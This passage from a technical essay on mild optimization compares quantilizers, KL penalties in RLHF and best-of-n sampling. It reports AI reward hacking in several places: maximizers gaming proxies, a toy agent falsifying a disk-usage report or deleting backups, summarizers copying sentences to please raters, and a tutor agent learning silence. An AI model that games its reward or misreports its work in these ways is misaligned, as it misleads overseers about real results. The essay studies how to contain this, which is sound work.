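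The maximizers gamed the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed up on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the Hopper robot leaned forward until it fell, and the pinball agent left the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers got a better true reward than the maximizers in every task, but they beat plain imitation only on Hopper. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator there, while larger values of q brought little improvement. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

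These results don't match the theory, which predicted that quantilizers would do best in the pinball task, the only one where the hidden part never rises above zero. Carey notes that the theorem leaves out two sources of error: the program has only samples from the base distribution, and it learns only an approximation of the quantilizer. The amount of data may also matter, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 games for Hopper but about four for pinball. All the experiments compare quantilizers with the two extremes, so they can't show whether quantilizing is better than other ways of staying close to human behaviour.

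### One choice after another

Agents usually act many times, and the cap weakens quickly if it applies to each choice separately. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 0.125. If the agent quantilizes over pairs of numbers, it samples from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always lie between 0.875 and 1, and such pairs become 64 times as likely. In general, a sequence of n separate choices can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely, which is 1,024 times for ten choices with q = 0.5.

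One solution is to assume that the harm from a sequence is the sum of the harms from its parts. Each part then does at most 1/q times the ordinary harm, and so does the whole. Taylor's counterexample is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with both equally likely under the base distribution. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. An agent could choose trades that spell out a dangerous AI. Each trade would be only twice as likely as usual, but the whole sequence would almost never occur by chance.

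Quantilizing over whole plans or policies instead restores the original bound. An agent can still pick its actions one at a time if it draws each from the whole-plan distribution, conditioned on its earlier choices. For most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate those conditional probabilities exactly.

Vanessa Kosoy found a middle way, which she calls quantilal control. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a fixed number of states, its action and its current state determine the probabilities of the next one, and each state brings a reward. She attaches the hidden penalty to states. The designers assume that it averages at most 1 under a reference policy σ, and the agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

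Σ Zπ(s) · R(s) − η · maxₛ [Zπ(s)/Zσ(s)]

Zπ(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, with later moments counting for less. R(s) is the reward, and η sets the weight of the penalty. The second term covers the worst case, in which the whole penalty falls on the state whose share has grown most. If the reference policy spends 2% of its time in a server room and the new policy spends 10%, the ratio is 5, the same as for an action under a 0.2-quantilizer.

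Kosoy showed that a computer can approximate the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extends this to an exact solution. So quantilizing in such a setting isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the penalties still add up over time, and the trading program avoids them unless each state records the whole history of trades, which makes the number of states astronomical.

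### Goals that people rarely reach

Unless q is very small, a quantilizer is unlikely to reach a goal that ordinary behaviour almost never reaches. If ordinary behaviour reaches a goal with probability p, a quantilizer reaches it with probability at most p/q. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would succeed. For an even chance of success, q must be no larger than two in a million, so the bound on hidden costs is at least 500,000 times the ordinary level.

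A bound that loose tells the designers very little. It is more useful to ask what fraction of the successful plans are harmful. If q equals p and the proxy ranks successful plans first, the quantilizer samples from the successful plans in their ordinary proportions, so it causes harm at that same rate. If one ordinary plan in ten million is both successful and harmful, such harm is very rare in daily life, but the quantilizer causes it 10% of the time. A commenter on *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) accepts quantilizing for tasks such as stacking blocks, but is much less hopeful about more demanding uses.

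The title of that discussion suggests skipping the very highest-scoring actions, because they are the most likely to be exploits. According to the same comment, this helps if disasters come from actions at the 99.99th percentile and the task needs only the 99th. Designers who knew exactly how the proxy's errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and choose the action there directly, though small mistakes about the errors can change the answer a lot. In the disk-space example, skipping the top 1% removes the falsified report, but the next 20% of behaviour is almost entirely deleting backups, and the expected irreversible change rises slightly, from 76.05 to 76.25.

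A more fundamental criticism, from 2021, is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ achieves about as much, whatever the goal, as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits. For q = 1/1,024 that means ten bits. The argument runs in both directions:

- If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has an ordinary probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must therefore do at least as well.
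- If a computer generates a long list of strategies from the base distribution, one from the top 2⁻ⁿ will probably turn up within the first few times 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer needs only about n bits to give that entry's position, plus a fixed number to describe the list.

The critic concluded that quantilizers fail as a safety proposal, since MIRI had already considered restricting an AI system's output and found this unsatisfactory.

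The equivalence concerns how well the two agents score on their goal, and it leaves out hidden costs. It also assumes a base distribution that favours short descriptions, and human behaviour does not favour them. A program that would seize control of a network might be short, but people hardly ever write one, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour will hardly ever choose it. The comparison fits human behaviour better if the optimizer uses, say, two bits to pick the best of four human attempts, which makes no attempt more than four times as likely as before. The number of bits therefore matters less than the distribution they select from. The criticism still has some force for very small q, because a long enough list of human attempts will contain some very strange ones.

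### Choosing q

The bound also doesn't determine which value of q designers should use. Armstrong, whose argument about satisficers started much of this debate, raises this problem for all agents that only partly maximize. If q is too large, the agent samples many mediocre actions, but if it is too small, every action left in the top fraction may be harmful. In one possible world, the true value of the agent's actions might collapse when q falls below 0.1, while in another it might keep rising until q is 0.001. Designers can't tell which world they are in if they can't specify the true objective.

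As a tentative remedy, Armstrong proposed changing the task. If the agent needs to make one paperclip, and its designers leave suitable tools and steel within reach, there should be many safe plans that score almost as well as the best one. The agent could then pick at random among plans within a few percent of the top score. This approach relies on the designers' judgement that a safe and simple plan exists. That judgement is reasonable for a paperclip, but less so for most tasks people would want a powerful AI system to do.

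Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) tries to derive the amount of optimization from evidence. The agent learns a probability distribution over possible utility functions from examples that people have scored. Its designers test this distribution on examples held back from training, which gives a bound on how wrong it is in ordinary situations. The agent then chooses the distribution over plans that has the highest worst-case value across all utility functions compatible with the bound. In Gillen's toy examples, with 40 possible plans, this gives effective values of q from 0.63 down to 0.02, with smaller values where the evidence about the objective is better. The result is often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring plans because the estimates of their value are too uncertain.

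This answers Armstrong's objection only for situations like those in the test set. A plan unlike any that people have scored may have an ordinary probability near zero, and the test then provides almost no information about it. Gillen also concedes that a quantilizer might still build a maximizer or turn itself into one. His best guess at a remedy is to add Alexander Turner's attainable utility penalty, an impact measure from the other line of research, to discourage plans that gain too much power.

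### Few direct successors

Taylor's rule has a few clear descendants, most of them from before 2024. Carey, Kosoy and Gillen all start from it by name, although Gillen noticed only days before publishing that Taylor had proved something very similar eight years earlier. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023) describes how a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, set out to study variations of the original algorithm. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. As of July 2026 it listed no posts from that year and one from 2025, "Gravitizing Quantization", which seems from its title to be about something else. Successors may exist outside the forum under other names, but work that builds directly on Taylor's rule has clearly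 slowed.

Carey reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered quantilization independently of Taylor in 2017, while working on how a robot can plan with a learned model of its surroundings. Their proxy was the performance the model predicted, and the danger was that the robot would exploit the model's mistakes.

A recent method for training language models comes close to Taylor's cap by another route. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an answer's raw reward with its percentile among the reference policy's answers, and trains under a KL penalty of strength β. At β = 0.1 only the top 23% of answers become more likely than before, at 0.01 the top 5%, and at 0.001 the top 1%. Unlike a quantilizer, the trained model keeps some probability on every answer. But the ideal policy for this objective can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most

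1/(β · (1 − e^(−1/β)))

which for small β is almost exactly 1/β. At β = 0.1 no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely, which is the cap that a 0.1-quantilizer would impose. Taylor's bound on hidden costs therefore applies to that ideal policy too, with the reference model as the base distribution. No documented influence connects the two methods, so the relation is a resemblance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is further away still: it shares the quantilizer's concern with exploitable rewards, but its remedy is to make the reward estimates pessimistic.

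## The KL penalty in language-model training

Few people have built quantilizers, but developers routinely train language models under another limit defined relative to ordinary behaviour, the KL penalty. It deducts more reward the further the trained model moves from a fixed reference policy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is the most popular way to restrain this kind of training, and most implementations used it as of 2026. The reference policy does much the same job as a quantilizer's base distribution, but the researchers who introduced the penalty name a source other than quantilizers, and the two rules give quite different protection against a rare exploit.

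### Reward minus divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a version of the language model GPT-2. The tasks included continuing passages from books in a cheerful style and summarizing news articles. For each passage, the model wrote four continuations and a human picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score continuations by how much people would like them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

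The reward model's score is a proxy objective, since it only estimates what people would choose. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the model on a modified reward. For a response y, it is

R(y) = r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives this response, and ρ(y) is the probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. If the trained model gives a response ten times as often as the reference policy does, the deduction is β · ln 10, or about 2.3β. A response that has become rarer earns a small bonus. Averaged over everything the trained model writes, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The training objective is therefore

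J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

where the average E is also over the trained model's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat.

The penalty is averaged over the trained model's own responses, so it is large when the model often writes things that the reference policy rarely would. It is much smaller when the model only stops writing some of the things that the reference policy would. A model that dropped half of the reference policy's responses, by probability, and kept the rest in proportion would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses other ways of measuring the distance, but notes that most practical implementations use this one.

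Developers can fix β in advance or adjust it during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. So in some experiments they set a target divergence, raising β when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when below. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones.

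### The policy that scores best under the penalty

A short calculation gives the best possible policy for this objective. Let Z be the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β · ln Z. When we put this into the objective, ρ cancels out:

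J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

The formula reweights the reference policy in favor of responses with higher reward. Every β points of extra reward multiply a response's odds against another response by e, about 2.7. If β is very large, the model barely changes, and as β approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the top-scoring response. A response that is impossible under the reference policy remains impossible, as it would under a quantilizer.

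Real training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward function, which let them estimate the ideal policy by drawing many samples from ρ and reweighting them. After two million training texts, their models received clearly less reward than the ideal policy at the same divergence, though further training largely closed the gap.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the formula is an application of Bayes' rule. The prior is the reference policy, which describes what the model would write before any feedback. The evidence is the factor exp(r(y)/β), which gives more weight to responses that better fit people's preferences, and the posterior is π*. On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. A weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as nearly certain, while *Conditioning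 Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest.

On this reading, the penalty matters even with a perfect reward, because maximizing reward alone puts all probability on the single best text. A model that writes the same text every time is of little use, however good that text is. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that methods that match a target distribution without maximizing reward also work well, while maximizing reward without the penalty leads to collapse. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it stays near a distribution, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for it.

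The equivalence is exact, and researchers still rely on it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, proves it again for whole sequences of an agent's states. But the update treats the reward as evidence, so errors in the reward model carry over into the posterior even when the update is correct. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy that training can exploit. They also concede that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β, so designers still have to decide how far to trust the reward.

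### What the penalty was meant to do

Ziegler and colleagues give several purposes for the KL penalty. It encourages varied output, as an entropy bonus would. It also keeps the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model, because a reward model trained on one kind of text may give meaningless scores to another. For the style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task, because raters judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

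The second purpose comes closest to the worry behind mild optimization. Samples from a model trained without the penalty show how much it matters. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced human raters and rewarded positive sentiment. The model learned to continue quite different passages with the same string, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such output an average score equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

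Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus without a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The output became somewhat more varied, but it was still gibberish and scored just as well. So the KL penalty must have kept the other models readable mainly by keeping them close to a model of natural language, not by making their output more varied.

An accident during the project showed the limits of this protection. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced nonsense, but with both reversed, training pushed the model towards the worst-rated text while keeping it fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training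 had finished. A reference policy learned from the web can write such text fluently, so keeping the model close to it does little to prevent that text.

The penalty also does not rule out exploits that produce fluent text. On the summarization tasks, the fully trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. Copying keeps a summary accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters also used it as a quick check, and that the models learned to satisfy that check. Copied sentences are natural English, so a penalty for moving away from the reference policy could not be expected to prevent copying.

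### From control theory to language models

The 2019 paper is explicit about where the penalty came from: "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". The earlier of these two works is *Sequence Tutor*, by Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017). They trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, and then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed rules of music theory. A frozen copy of the original network supplied the probability of each note. The objective was

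E[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

where q is the new model, p is the frozen one and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives the objective of 2019, with c in the place of β.

Jaques and colleagues derive their method from KL control, which they describe as a branch of stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering systems that behave partly at random. They credit KL control to Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and their co-authors. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) summarizes Todorov's version of the problem. A system in state x moves to state x′ with probability p(x′|x) if nobody intervenes. A controller replaces these probabilities with others, u(x′|x), and pays a cost at each step:

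α · q(x) + KL(u(·|x)‖p(·|x))

Here q(x) is the cost of being in state x, and α is its weight. The divergence measures how much the controller changes the system's normal behaviour.

The approach was attractive partly for computational reasons. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that finding the best control in such problems reduces to probabilistic inference, which let them use approximate inference for block-stacking and multi-agent tasks too complex to solve exactly. The Bayesian reading of RLHF therefore revives an idea from control theory, and Korbak and colleagues place their argument within that tradition.

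Todorov's version of the KL penalty looks more like an impact limit than the version used in language-model training does. Its divergence compares what a system does under control with what it would do if left alone, as an impact measure does when its baseline is inaction. Applied to language models, the formula limits optimization, because the system is only the text so far and the divergence compares how the trained model and the reference policy would continue it. A short message that persuades someone to delete a database may be very probable under the reference policy, and the penalty does not measure what happens to the database.

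Researchers outside AI safety also worried about bad objectives. Jaques and colleagues warned in 2017 that suitable rewards are hard to design and that hand-made ones often "cannot be fully trusted". They also distrusted the training data, which could contain biases, and the penalty let them combine reward and data without relying fully on either. The second work that Ziegler and colleagues name, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), applies the method to chatbots trained on a fixed collection of conversations, using signals such as the user's sentiment as rewards. A program that learns this way tends to overestimate the value of actions it has seldom seen, and it can't correct the error by trying them. The penalty kept the chatbots among familiar responses, which is close to the later aim of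 keeping a policy where the reward model is valid.

Later writers describe the same ancestry. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) traces the penalty through Ziegler and Jaques to Todorov and Kappen. It also gives a proof of the optimum, which it says the 2019 paper mentioned without a reference or derivation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents RLHF under the heading of KL-regularized control. The KL penalty thus has a clearly stated ancestor, but that ancestor is control theory. Todorov published his formulation in 2006 and 2007, before Armstrong's first proposals on reduced impact and well before the quantilizer.

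### Christiano's part

The early safety proposals may have had some influence on the 2019 paper. Paul Christiano, one of its eight authors, had contact with both lines of that work. He helped start MIRI's 2016 agenda, and Armstrong thanks him in a 2012 post on reduced-impact AI.

The 2019 paper cites neither Taylor nor Armstrong. It also doesn't cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which two of its own authors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped to write, so the omissions are weak evidence of what the authors had read. The paper does cite safety research on other subjects, such as training AI systems through debate, which it discusses as a possible use for its methods. The authors may have seen no reason to cite safety work for a penalty they had taken from elsewhere.

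Armstrong's thanks show that Christiano had an opportunity to carry ideas from one field to the other. They may also help explain why he would have found a restraint on optimization attractive. They don't show that he suggested the KL term, or that he connected it with reduced impact, which is a different kind of limit. The documented source accounts for the formula and for most of the reasons given for it, including distrust of the reward. A draft or a recollection from one of the authors could still reveal a second influence. Without such evidence, we can say only that the KL penalty resembles the quantilizer.

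### A limit on the average and a cap on each action

Quantilization and the KL penalty can both be described as Bayesian updates of a prior. A quantilizer's prior is the base distribution, which it updates on the information that the action lies in the top fraction q. This update rules out every action below the cutoff and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, whereas the KL penalty multiplies each output's prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

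The table uses the earlier disk-space example, whose four plans have proxy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 100. It compares ordinary behaviour with the ideal KL-penalized policy at two values of β and with a quantilizer.

| | Ordinary behaviour | KL penalty, β = 20 | KL penalty, β = 13.35 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compress logs | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| B. Delete temporary files | 30% | 25% | 14% | 0% |
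| C. Delete old backups | 19% | 43% | 39% | 95% |
| D. Falsify the usage report | 1% | 17% | 42% | 5% |
| Divergence in nats | 0 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Average proxy score | 34.4 | 55.6 | 71.7 | 62.0 |
| Average irreversible change | 16.7 | 35.8 | 32.6 | 76.1 |

At β = 20, the KL-penalized policy stays much closer to ordinary behaviour than the quantilizer does, with a divergence of 0.60 nats against 1.61. But it falsifies the report 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the quantilizer. Lowering β until the divergences match raises the falsification rate to 42%. Reducing the rate to 5% would require a β of about 38, which would lower the average proxy score to about 44.

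A KL penalty limits a policy's average departure from ordinary behaviour, so the policy can still make one action far more common. A quantilizer limits how much more common each action can become. No policy within 0.60 nats of ordinary behaviour has a higher average proxy score than the KL-penalized policy at β = 20, and, as *when to use quantilization* explains, no policy that obeys the quantilizer's cap beats the quantilizer. Despite its cap, the quantilizer deletes the backups more than twice as often as the KL-penalized policy does and causes about twice as much irreversible change.

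The difference is greatest for very rare actions. Suppose a response normally has a probability of one in a billion, and a policy raises it to one in a hundred while keeping everything else in proportion. The divergence is only 0.15 nats, because the large log ratio applies to just 1% of responses. At β = 20, this change improves the penalized objective if the response scores more than about 300 points above the average. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 could raise the same response to at most five in a billion. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve this problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not rare enough to ignore.

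The KL-penalized policy also responds to the size of a score, while a quantilizer uses only the ranking. If the false usage report shows 200 units of free space instead of 100, the quantilizer still chooses it 5% of the time, but the KL-penalized policy at β = 20 now chooses it 97% of the time. Setting a target for the divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did, reduces this effect. Keeping the divergence at 0.60 nats would require a β of about 48, and the policy would then falsify the report 24% of the time. The percentile scores of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* avoid the problem more directly.

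Designers can also derive a bound on hidden costs from a KL limit, but they need to know a maximum cost, M, that no action can exceed. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats then raises the expected cost by at most M · √(K/2). In the example, M is 80 units of irreversible change and K is 0.60, so the increase is at most about 44. The quantilizer's bound requires only the average cost of ordinary behaviour, not a maximum. This difference matters if designers fear a disaster whose size they can't estimate.

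All these figures come from a choice among four plans. A language model chooses among an enormous number of texts, and the divergences in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments were correspondingly larger. A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/q), so reaching their target of 10 nats would require a q of about 1 in 22,000 or smaller, and the bound on hidden costs would then be at least 22,000 times the ordinary level. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so a divergence of 10 nats typically changes each token's probability by a factor of only about 1.5.

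## How far KL penalties and best-of-n sampling hold back reward exploitation

A KL penalty constrains a language model during training, whereas best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. For each prompt, a program draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that a larger n raises the expected reward, but each extra response requires additional computation and raises the expected reward by less than the one before.

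This procedure has the same kind of cap as a quantilizer. It can return a response y only if y came up in at least one of the n draws. If ρ(y) is the reference policy's probability of giving y, the probability P(y) of returning it therefore satisfies

P(y) ≤ 1 − (1 − ρ(y))ⁿ ≤ n · ρ(y)

Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, the same cap that a quantilizer with q = 1/n imposes. Taylor's bound on hidden costs therefore also applies, with n in place of 1/q.

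In the disk-space example, choosing the best of five plans leads to falsifying the report 5% of the time, deleting the backups 62% and deleting temporary files 30%. The average proxy score is about 55, almost the same as under a KL penalty with β = 20, which leads to falsification 17% of the time. However, the average irreversible change is 51, compared with 36 under that penalty and 76 for the quantilizer with q = 0.2.

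The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.81 nats for n = 5. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is only an upper bound, and the true divergence in the disk-space example is 0.73 nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that, for a given divergence, best-of-n is close to optimal in how often its responses beat the reference policy's. To avoid drawing n responses for every prompt, the paper trains a model to imitate the selected ones, but the cap on divergence then depends on how accurately the model imitates them.

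*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature that makes the selection less strict. As n grows, the output distribution approaches the ideal KL-penalized policy. The cap of n still applies because the method returns one of its n draws.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the mathematics of best-of-n sampling to earlier work on language models: the divergence formula to work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), and a way of estimating average scores to work on question-answering by Nakano and colleagues (2021). It also gives rejection sampling and reranking as other names for the method. These credits don't establish who first used the method, but they give no sign that it came from quantilizers. If either earlier paper stated that it did, the grade would change from resemblance to stated descent.

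### Measuring over-optimization with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI wanted to measure how true reward changes as a model optimizes a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

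The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. At n = 60,000, the cap guarantees only that hidden costs are no more than 60,000 times their ordinary level.

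Larger proxy models and more training data reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This mildly eases the worry that more capable systems exploit a wrong objective more, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

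Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the proxy score at a given divergence rose, but the gold score stayed the same. The penalty affected the gold score only by making training settle at a smaller divergence, so they compare its effect to early stopping, which Taylor and colleagues had described as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. The higher proxy score fits the theory, since the ideal KL-penalized policy gets as much proxy reward as its divergence allows.

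A KL penalty can prevent over-optimization if it stops the model before actual quality peaks. But developers can't locate that peak from the penalty's formula or from the proxy score, which keeps rising past it. They need an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, to choose the penalty's strength.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how much the model changes at each step, and for unknown reasons this limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. The gold model is a stand-in for human ratings. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and leaves out any gap between human ratings and what people really want.

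### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* asks whether a small divergence can guarantee a good outcome when the reward is partly wrong. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, e^(−at), however small a is. In that case, the proof constructs a policy that gets a high reward almost without moving away from the reference policy:

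1. Choose a high reward t, and let p(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down all the others to make room.
3. The chosen responses each score at least t, so together they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p(t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

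Suppose p(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. Setting t = 1,000 gives the earlier case, in which a response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, and the average reward still rises by about 10 or more. If instead p(t) = e^(−t), the same increase requires a divergence of about 10 nats however large t is.

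Since c can be any number, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. If the true utility has a light tail, its average can barely change at such small divergences, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error. The argument applies to language models because reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over texts. The theorem predicts that true utility returns to the reference policy's level, so the optimization is wasted but not disastrous, despite the name "catastrophic".

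Best-of-n sampling would limit this policy much more tightly. To raise a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, n would have to be at least ten million. But very strong selection has a similar problem. The paper proves that if a process accepts only responses with U above some threshold, and the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility falls back to its original level as the threshold rises. Since a quantilizer also keeps only the highest-scoring responses, the same conclusion applies to it as q approaches zero.

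The theory also implies that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if error and utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore tests whether the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, are light-tailed. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's results were less clear.

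A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing that would make the construction work. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.03, and the divergence would be 13 nats because the chat model was so unlikely to write it. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could have missed much better exploits. The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't establish whether training finds them.

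Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which light-tailed error doesn't explain. "Catastrophic Goodhart" suggests that error and utility may not be independent in real reward models. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones. Strong selection then favours mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, even without heavy tails. The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far.

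### Imitators that cannot rule things out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a problem with using a predictive model as the reference policy. Developers want to keep a system close to people they trust, but they only have a model that predicts those people. Training makes the model give reasonable probabilities to what people do, but doesn't ensure that it gives zero probability to what they would never do. If the model gives a 1% probability to an action that a trusted person would never take, a system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

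Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts humans well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until a new event E, and afterwards predicts a plan for getting nearly maximal reward. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is about 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. An agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to the high-reward plan, adding roughly Δ bits of divergence in total, even if no human would follow that plan.

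More training data helps little, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling have the same weakness when they start from a learned imitator, since they cap a plan's probability only at a multiple of the imitator's. But if Δ is 30, the imitator gives the plan a probability of about one in a billion, and a best-of-1,000 choice over whole plans would select it at most once in a million times.

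To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and its divergence from the reference policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The researchers used a hard limit because a fixed penalty was difficult to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward overwhelmed the penalty.

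The agents learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from starting the pattern of silence, and continuing it added very little. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agents were silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence is only a few hundredths of a nat per token.

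The experiment supports only part of the theory, since Mixtral is far from the ideal imitator and silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every plausible model of the trusted person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among them, a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. Nobody can yet compute such an imitator for a realistic system, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

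### Penalizing unusual states

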